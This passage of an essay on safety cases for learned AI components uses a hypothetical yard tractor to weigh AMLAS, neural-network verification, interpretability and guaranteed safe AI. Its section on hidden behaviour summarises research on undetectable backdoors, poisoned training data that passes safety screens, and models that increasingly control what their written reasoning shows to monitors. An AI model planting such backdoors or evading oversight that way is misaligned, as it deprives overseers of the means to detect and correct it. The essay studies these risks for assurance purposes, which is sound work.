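A maker could complete all six stages of AMLAS and still have a dangerous detector, because documenting development doesn't make a network better at detecting people. SMIRK's makers completed every stage, but their safety case still contains a borrowed threshold and a requirement that the system doesn't meet as written. Similarly, although Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work on the reliability of AI, they don't count it as assurance unless it justifies a limit on how often the system fails.

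Defenders of AMLAS can reply that it also requires test results for the particular model, and that records of the process help people judge whether to believe those results. Finding 99 per cent of the pedestrians in test images shows very little about a detector if its developers trained it on the same images. Evidence that separate teams handled the training and test data removes that doubt. A published case also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they can by comparing SMIRK's requirements with its results.

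This is a good reply when the makers claim a moderate miss rate, such as one person in 2,000, because they can test for that rate and use AMLAS to show that the tests were fair. If the detector is allowed to miss only one person in two million, most of the confidence would have to come from the process records, and AMLAS offers no way to convert those records into a failure rate.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, trace the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI systems and suggest extensions to conventional methods. They expect that combining these extensions may bring confidence in autonomous AI systems closer to the confidence engineers have in conventional ones.

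The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training favours common cases over rare ones. They recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and collecting training data until the component meets every target. A separate team should decide what data the tests require.

An overall limit, such as the tractor's one miss in 2,000 encounters, is not enough. Suppose one encounter in 100 involves someone crouching to check a tyre. A detector that misses 5 per cent of these people and nobody else just meets the limit. If a new inspection routine in the yard raises the share of encounters with someone crouching to one in ten, the same detector misses one person in 200. With a separate target for crouching people, the makers would have found the weakness before the routine changed.

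## How far can a learned model be inspected?

Since testing alone can't support a rate such as one miss in two million, the makers of a learned detector might hope to gain confidence by looking inside it. Engineers do this routinely with ordinary software. For example, the program in the yard tractor's guard might take the distances from one lidar sweep, find the smallest in the tractor's path, and send the stop command if it is 8 metres or less. If a sweep has 360 distances and each can take 10,000 values, there are 10<sup>1440</sup> possible sweeps, far too many to test. But a reviewer can reason that if any distance in the path is 8 metres or less, the smallest is too, so the program sends the command. This reasoning covers every sweep, and the reviewer can point to the line of code behind each step.

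Computers can do some of this reviewing. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between programs that check other programs automatically.

### Why reading the weights does not help

Engineers can also see everything inside a neural network. Each of its units, called a neuron, typically multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

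*y* = max(0, *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> + *b*).

Given enough time, an engineer could repeat the network's whole calculation by hand for any picture. This would give the network's answer for that picture, but no reason to expect the right answer for the next one. Nobody wrote a rule that people may be crouching, so a reviewer can't find one to check. A reviewer who finds a weight of 0.37 also can't tell what would go wrong if it were 0.36.

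According to Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, learned systems change what engineers have to understand. Engineers can trace the logic of ordinary software, but they can only characterise the behaviour of a learned system. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand a learned component well enough to have very high confidence in it, and they regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

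### Proofs about a region of inputs

Formal verification tries to recover the reviewer's kind of reasoning by proving that a network has some property for every input in a stated region. Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. Let *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) be the score that the network gives to label *k* for picture *x*, and let *c* be its label for the original picture *x*⁰. The network is locally robust at *x*⁰ with tolerance ε if

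*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) > *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) for every other label *k* and every *x* with |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>⁰| ≤ ε for all *i*.

Each *x*<sub>i</sub> is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps. A tolerance of 1/255 lets each value move up or down by one step. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the region contains up to about 10<sup>1466</sup> digital pictures.

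A verifier covers every input in a given region by calculating with ranges instead of single values. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs and two hidden neurons, *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), and report a person whenever *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> is positive.

1. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then *h*<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.3 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.2. The difference is at least 0.1, so the network reports a person throughout the region.
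2. If the inputs may lie between 0.3 and 0.7, *h*<sub>1</sub> may be as low as 0.1 and *h*<sub>2</sub> as high as 0.4. The difference could apparently fall to −0.3, so the proof fails. But these two extremes never occur together, and the calculation has been too pessimistic.
3. The verifier can split the region to remove the pessimism. Where *x*<sub>1</sub> is no greater than *x*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> is zero and the difference is at least 0.1. Everywhere else the difference equals 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. The proof now succeeds for the wider region.

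Verification is slow because of splitting. Each neuron that is zero in only part of the region may need a split, and 30 such neurons can produce a billion cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest comparison of these tools. Thirteen tools took part, and the organisers set 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. The networks included the following:

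| Purpose | Type of network | Parameters (weights and constants) | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify that a control system stays safe | Fully connected, some with shortcuts between layers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classify small pictures | Vision transformer, related to the networks in language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
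| Classify pictures into 200 categories | Convolutional, the traditional type for images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classify larger photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The tools can't necessarily verify every network in the competition fully. Some tasks on the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were reduced to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. A language model with 32 billion parameters is more than 200 times as large as the largest network in the competition.

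Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but it then tends to make more mistakes. One set of tasks in the competition comes from networks trained in this way. Before the competition, its proposer ran the leading verifier on 10,000 test pictures for each network:

| Pictures and tolerance | Correct on the original picture | Correct, and proved for the whole region | No result within 1,000 seconds |
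|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The network built for the wider tolerance on CIFAR-10 misclassifies more than 40% of the original pictures. So if the tractor's makers chose a detector because it was easy to verify, they might put more workers in danger.

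A maker who uses a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Verifiers contain bugs, so the competition includes tasks with known answers, and a team loses 150 points for a wrong result but earns 10 for a correct one. Two researchers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. Verifiers may be getting easier to build, but a safety case still has to give reasons to trust the one it relies on. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so when two scores are nearly equal, the answer can depend on the machine.

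### Why a robust detector can still miss people

If a verifier proves that the tractor's detector is robust on one test picture of a worker beside a trailer, the safety case can state that no change to that picture within the tolerance makes the detector miss the worker. This is useful against slight sensor noise, but it is a very small part of what the makers need.

If the worker takes one step to the side, many pixels change from dark to bright, and the new picture lies far outside the region. Some of the competition's tasks use camera movement instead of independent pixel changes, which is closer to the changes the tractor encounters. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which the tractor, at 5 metres per second, covers in two millionths of a second.

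A robust answer can also be wrong. If the detector mistakes a man in dark overalls for a shadow, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake in every slightly altered version of the picture. Robustness means that the network's answers agree with each other, not that they match what is in the yard. Checking them against the yard would require a formal definition of a person, which nobody has.

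Proofs are more useful when a network has only a few inputs, each with a plain physical meaning, because they can then cover the whole range in which the network will work. Suppose the tractor used a small network to choose its speed from the distance to the nearest obstacle, its present speed, the weight of the trailer and the slope. A verifier might prove that the network never sets a speed above 2 metres per second when the obstacle is within 15 metres, whatever the other three values are. A reviewer would then have the same kind of reason to trust the network as to trust the guard's program. But the proof depends on the measured distance being correct, so it would not protect anyone the sensors missed.

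### Do neurons have readable jobs?

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a trained network do. A neuron's output is called its activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is strong. If one neuron fired only for wheels and another only for faces, a reviewer could study the network like a circuit diagram.

Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that fires for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model. A safety case can rely on findings about the second model only if it represents the original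 network accurately.

In October 2026 Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks that flaws in early network designs and weak tools made neurons look more confused than they were. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. He had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception network. When he trained a version with newer design features, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them.

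In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an earlier model, even by its loosest measure.

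Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on judgement. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic, but it also fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A researcher could conclude that it represents one concept or several, depending on how weak an activation they count and whether they think these subjects belong together.

In work for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view using a different measure, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, a neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".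 Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap measured these contributions with a tool called the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the J-lens suffered from noisy data and have since improved it.

### Does this make the model less opaque?

Several groups now agree that neurons are easier to study than researchers had believed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's behaviour can be traced through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Other researchers doubt Cammarata's larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of leading models at less than 0.01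 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

A safety case needs to show how much of the model's behaviour the readable part explains. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, measured this on one language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in most of the model's neurons raised its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual text, by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron's job. Using only that description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

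These are good results for research, but they are averages, and safety depends on rare cases. If a model does something dangerous once in a million words, removing the neurons responsible would hardly change its average loss. The 95 per cent figure is also less informative for a neuron that seldom fires. If the judging model had the same error rate whether or not the neuron fired, and the neuron fired in one passage in a thousand, the judging model would make about 50 false predictions of firing for every correct one.

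The number of neurons matters too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grows from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each neuron's description would need about 800 hours to follow the largest model through a single token. AI agents could read the descriptions instead, but the safety case would then depend on those agents. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

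The new work weakens the belief that a network's parts have no describable function. But the reviewer of the guard's program had an argument from the parts to the behaviour of the whole for every input, and the new work doesn't yet provide one for a network. Knowing what every routine in the guard's program is for would not be enough to show that the tractor brakes at 8 metres. Even if Cammarata's estimates are right, a model with a million neurons would have between 40,000 and 80,000 poles that nobody understands, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on a few of them.

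Interpretability can still help engineers decide what to test. Suppose the tractor's makers find a neuron in the obstacle detector that responds to the reflective stripes on work jackets. When they switch it off, the detector misses most of the people in their test pictures. They then have reason to suspect that it misses visitors in ordinary coats, and can check by taking pictures of such visitors. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had a comparable weakness with its construction worker, but its makers could see it only because they had happened to include him in the tests.

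Inspection can also show that a reassuring test result is misleading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined language models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who relied only on the models' poor exam scores might have claimed in a safety case that the knowledge was gone.

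### Behaviour that somebody has hidden

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger known to whoever planted it. For example, a dishonest supplier might deliver a detector that finds people in every test but ignores anyone carrying a particular pattern.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that inspection can't always find such behaviour. They call a backdoor undetectable if no inspection procedure *D* that runs in a feasible time can tell a backdoored model from a clean one:

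|*P*(*D* accepts the clean model) − *P*(*D* accepts the backdoored model)| ≈ 0.

More exactly, the difference becomes negligible as the planter uses a longer secret key. The theorem has two versions, which depend on how much the inspector can see:

| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to any inputs the inspector chooses | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
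| The whole model and its training data | Certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed | Certain mathematical problems have no fast solution |

Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, and secure websites already depend on digital signatures. The proof for an inspector with full access doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way. It also concerns a skilled adversary who deliberately hides something, so it doesn't show how often models acquire hidden faults by accident.

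The theorem also limits formal verification. A correct verifier never certifies a region that contains a hidden trigger. If it runs in a feasible time and can't distinguish the clean model from the backdoored one, it must almost always refuse to certify the clean model too. The makers of the networks in the second row of the table would then almost never get a proof of robustness from it, even if their network had no backdoor.

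Inspectors can still find some hidden behaviour, because the theorem rules out only a method that works on every model. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had trained into the altered models. An auditor who finds nothing has some evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the method has found before, but none against an undetectable backdoor.

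Makers might try to exclude hidden behaviour earlier by screening the training data, but two recent experiments give reasons for caution. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test in which an AI model, after enough attempts, produced data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved contrary to its developers' intentions. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in small models, poisoned data that had little effect on its own could create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

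Neither experiment shows how common such data are, and both used small models. But they undermine two arguments a maker might put in a safety case: that a data set is harmless because it passed a screen, and that a few bad examples can't matter in a large and otherwise clean collection. The second experiment also suggests that checking each batch separately is not enough, since the effect can come from the combination. The maker would have to examine the finished mixture and the model trained on it, and control who supplies the data.

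Developers of language models can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, because models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what the written reasoning shows.

If the tractor's guard can support the safety claim on its own, none of this affects the argument. The makers need evidence about hidden behaviour only for models inside the trusted base.

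### Claims about one named failure

Some leading interpretability researchers no longer make complete understanding of a model their main aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved towards work that can help with safety soon, such as finding the cause of a particular unwanted behaviour. Nanda describes a similar change for his team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Safety cases can use this work because it produces claims narrow enough for the evidence to support.

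Dykstra sets out conditions under which people can responsibly rely on a partial understanding of a system. They were written for the security of AI agents, but they also suit the detector and its dependence on jackets. Suppose the makers have retrained it with more pictures of people in ordinary clothes. Their safety case might then contain the following:

- **Scope and assumptions:** in daylight, this version of the detector finds standing adults in the tractor's path whether or not they wear a reflective jacket.
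- **Evidence:** switching off the neuron for reflective stripes no longer makes the detector lose people, and it missed nobody in 3,000 representative encounters with people in ordinary coats. By the rule for statistical tests, this supports a miss rate below one in 1,000 for that group.
- **Responsibility:** a named engineer answers for the claim.
- **Remaining unknowns:** the makers have not described every neuron, and have not examined how the detector finds people who are crouching or partly hidden.
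- **Action:** if the detector misses somebody without a jacket, the yard manager restricts the tractor to lanes that people cannot enter.
- **Maintenance:** the claim lapses when anyone retrains the detector or changes the camera.

Unlike the 3,000 encounters alone, the neuron gives a reason for the earlier misses and some assurance that retraining removed the cause, so the result is less likely to depend on the particular coats in the test. But the network may still rely on the stripes through other neurons, so the makers need the encounters as well.

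They could not use the same evidence to claim that the detector has no other weakness of this sort. For that, they would need to know how likely their search was to find any weakness that existed. They could estimate this by asking colleagues to plant ten weaknesses in copies of the detector and counting how many the inspectors found. If the inspectors found nine, finding no others in the real detector would be encouraging, provided that its own weaknesses were as easy to find as the planted ones. Nobody knows whether they are, because the colleagues can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of.

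## Do maps, rules, training data and other background knowledge have to be covered?

A safety case should cover maps, speed rules and braking figures, because a program that reasons correctly from a false statement can still reach a dangerous conclusion. In the yard tractor's guard, one wrong number is enough to cause this. Makers may be tempted to treat such items as settled facts and leave them out, since an engineer can read them even without being able to make sense of a network's weights.

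### A correct program with a wrong number

The guard brakes at 8 metres because the tractor needs 7 metres to stop, which assumes a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. Suppose the makers measured this on dry concrete, and rain halves it to 1.25. The stopping distance becomes

5 × 0.4 + 25/(2 × 1.25) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres.

The lidar detects a person standing in the lane, the program sends the stop command at 8 metres, and the brakes act within 0.4 seconds. The guard's code is correct, but the tractor still hits the person at about 3.2 metres per second. A formal proof that the program sends the command at 8 metres would remain valid, but the safety claim is false because the tractor's operating conditions include rain.

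The same membership test applies to knowledge and equipment. If the true deceleration could differ from the recorded figure by any amount, the claim about people would no longer follow, so the recorded figure belongs to the trusted base. The planner's estimate of the quickest route between two docks does not belong to it, because an error in that estimate only wastes time.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a local model (what is around the system now) from a domain model (how things behave). The distinction helps developers decide how to check each item. The braking figure is part of the domain model. It may be right for months and then wrong across the whole yard on the first wet morning. The local model changes many times a second, and an error in it usually concerns one object or place. Developers can also train a domain model from data, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, but it then raises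 all the difficulties of a learned component.

The site map records local facts, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Suppose the guard takes a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second from the map wherever trailers are parked, because people step out from behind them. At that speed the tractor stops in about a metre. If the yard manager opens a new row of bays and nobody updates the map, the tractor passes the row at 5 metres per second. If a worker then steps out 3 metres ahead, the tractor hits them at about 4.5 metres per second. The map is therefore inside the trusted base for a claim that covers such workers, but outside it if the claim covers only people standing still at least 8 metres ahead and the guard ignores the map.

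### Rules that make sense one at a time

Many AI systems in the 1980s were "expert systems", which consisted largely of written rules about some subject and applied automatic deduction to them. Rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete as a set and produce wrong answers. Bloomfield and Rushby count this among the reasons for the demise of expert systems.

Deduction has improved a great deal since then. Some modern solvers issue a certificate that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a separate program can check it. But the premises may come from an informal description that nobody has validated. Deduction can also take exponentially long, so a system with a deadline may have to act on a partial analysis.

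One rule might forbid the tractor from reversing while somebody is behind the trailer, and another might require it to leave the fire lane as soon as the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds when the tractor can only leave by reversing and a worker is behind the trailer, it cannot obey both rules. A solver could find this conflict before the tractor enters service if the engineers had written both rules in a formal language. The engineers would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

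Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a conflict of this kind in 2025. The company described it in a filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were supposed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, but also to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which included school buses. In some encounters, the software calculated that a car waiting for a bus might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car past the bus.

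The feature for priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The new predictions made the second rule apply in situations where only the first had applied before. A maker that rechecked the rules against each other only when somebody edited one could have missed this. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, and knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Its fix, which reached every affected car by 17 November, gives staying stopped priority over not impeding others.

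In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of the vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

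NHTSA has yet to determine the causes, but at least one case involved a false premise. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A car that ranks the two rules correctly can still pass a school bus illegally if its local model contains no signalling bus.

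### The pole that the map left unprotected

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
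2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The crash therefore required both the missing road edge in the map and the low score, and correcting either would have kept the car clear. Waymo corrected both in all 672 affected vehicles. Its filing describes the map work as ensuring that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the company already had a suitable rule that the map didn't meet.

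Ordinary driving might not have exposed either error. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

In May 2026, Waymo issued a recall after an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into the flooded section anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car's model of its surroundings included the flood, but the car responded wrongly. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduced the risk quickly, but it made the cars' safety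 depend on weather information and the map.

Maps also need to be updated for temporary changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered motorway construction zones. The authorities had planned these closures in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars out even though they failed to recognise the signs.

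### Training data as an unwritten specification

The training pictures and their labels determine what the tractor's learned detector counts as a person, and nobody writes down an exact definition. If the people who labelled the pictures drew boxes around everyone on foot but not around forklift drivers, the detector may learn to ignore a driver who is leaning out of the cab. No document contains a rule to ignore forklift drivers, so reviewers have no chance to object to it.

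The makers can recover part of this specification by writing instructions for the labellers and then checking the labels. If two people label the same pictures separately, their disagreements can show where the instructions are vague. The makers can also estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of labels. By the same rule as for test encounters, finding no errors in 300 labels would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one label in 100 is wrong.

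Training requires so much data that developers often use another AI system to label it, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't consider data labelled this way to be high quality. The problem is worse if the same system also labels the test pictures. If it overlooks people who are crouching, the detector learns to overlook them too, and the test counts each miss as a correct answer.

Labels can also be too inaccurate for the claim they are meant to support. In the Waymo recordings that Bansal and colleagues used, at least 2 per cent of the obstacle labels were inaccurate. The tractor's detector is allowed to miss only one person in 2,000 when it works alongside an independent guard. With labels as inaccurate as those in the Waymo recordings, wrong labels would outnumber the permitted misses by 40 to one. Someone would have to check every picture where the detector and the label disagree, and would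 still not find the people whom both had missed.

Coverage is easier to check, at least for features that somebody has listed. For example, four kinds of light, three kinds of weather, five postures and six kinds of clothing make 360 combinations. A program can count the pictures of each combination, and if there are none of a person in a dark coat crouching in the rain at dusk, the developers know what to photograph next. But the program can't detect a lack of pictures of people under umbrellas if nobody listed umbrellas as a feature.

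Whether the training data belong to the trusted base depends on how the makers support their claim. If the guard is good enough alone, neither the detector nor its training data belong to the base. If the claim relies on the detector's miss rate and the makers measured that rate in fair tests, the test pictures and their labels have to be right. Most faults in the training data would then show up as failed tests. But the training data still matter where tests are unlikely to expose a fault, as with very rare situations or deliberately poisoned data.

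### Systems that combine learned and written knowledge

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. In a typical design, a network turns sensor readings into statements such as "person, 9 metres ahead", and a program reasons from those statements. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that this combination is important for building reliable AI and that many successful systems already use it.

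They describe a range of assurances, from networks trained without any stated requirements, which need outside validation, to networks whose structure guarantees a requirement. Developers can also add a "shield layer", which gives zero probability to any output that would break a constraint. A shield layer on the tractor's planner could rule out every speed above the local limit, whatever the network had learned. But the limit would come from the site map, so if the map was wrong, the shield layer would enforce the wrong limit.

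*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared such systems with purely neural ones. Both used the same kind of network to process the input. The neural systems then passed the result to further learned layers, while the combined systems passed it to a written program. In one task, the system had to add up to five handwritten digits. Very high and very low totals are rare in random examples (only one set of five digits in 100,000 adds up to 45), so a network has little chance to learn them, whereas the program already contains the rules of addition. The combined systems had the advantage in tasks like this, where the logic is known and the input is complex, but not in every task.

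Some of the combined systems took shortcuts, reaching the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps. They were as accurate as the others but easier for an attacker to fool. Developers could notice the shortcuts because the intermediate steps were readable, an advantage over a network that outputs only an answer.

Readable knowledge can still be false. Chiatti and colleagues describe a program called AnyBURL that learned a rule from a large collection of biomedical facts: if a drug targets a gene, and the gene is associated with a symptom, the drug is likely to treat the symptom. A pharmacologist can see how this might fail, since the drug could affect the gene in a way that worsens the symptom. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that learning and logic seem to have complementary strengths, but think that combining them leaves the assurance problems of both. The tractor's makers would have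 to show both that the network's statements about the yard are accurate and that the rules are true and consistent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of written knowledge, which they called guaranteed safe AI. Its three core components are a world model, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave; a safety specification, which defines acceptable behaviour; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

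For the tractor, such a proof could use the distance that would be left over after a full stop,

*m* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*),

where *d* is the distance to the person and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the stopping formula. If the guard always orders full braking before *m* falls below zero, the tractor stops short of anyone standing still. The verifier has to check this for every speed and distance in the model. Quantities of this kind are called certificates, and they can be hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for them, as with proofs in Lean.

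The main attraction of the approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester would have thought of. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to hold for all cases.

The guarantee does not cover the wet yard. With *a* at 2.5, *m* is 1 metre when the guard brakes at 8 metres, and the proof succeeds, but on wet concrete the true value of *m* is −4 metres. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, stresses that a formal certificate establishes only the properties that the specification expresses, under its stated assumptions. He adds that a system that refuses every useful task, such as a tractor that never leaves its bay, satisfies a specification that only forbids things.

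Bloomfield and Rushby compare the proposal with the eight steps by which engineers develop a critical system and find that it addresses only three:

| Step | What it involves for the tractor | Component of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the yard, the weather and the people in it | World model |
| 2. System requirements | State what the tractor is for | None |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Find the circumstances that could lead to harm, such as wet concrete | None |
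| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and tolerable failure rates | Safety specification |
| 5. Requirements validation | Show that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | None |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the guard, brakes and planner will work | None |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the tractor and show that it meets the safety requirements | Verifier |
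| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all of this is enough | None |

They concede that the other steps may be implicit in the proposal. But they consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important, difficult and failure-prone, and want them to receive explicit attention.

A defender could reply that a good world model includes uncertainty. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up to develop such methods. The programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026), calls for modelling languages that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. If the tractor's model allowed any deceleration from 1.25 to 2.5, the proof would fail at 8 metres and the makers would discover the problem. This is a good answer, but only once somebody has thought of rain, which is the job of hazard analysis.

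The thesis also answers part of the objection more directly. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people state what they want, find hidden assumptions and examine unusual cases. These tools would support steps 2 to 5 and could make a list of hazards longer and better, but no proof can show that the list is complete.

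The programme's aims have changed considerably since it began in 2024. It was meant to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. OpenAI's models quickly translated their proof of the local smoothing conjecture into Lean, which suggests that he was right, at least for mathematics. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand to the programme's modelling and proof tools.

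In her thesis, Nora Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027. It has £59 million in total and is accepting applications for cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is much easier to model accurately than the behaviour of a yard full of people.

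### Keeping the premises true

Makers who rely on background knowledge need to record where each item came from and when it applies, check that the items agree, and find out during operation whether they still hold. For three of the tractor's items, the records might look like this:

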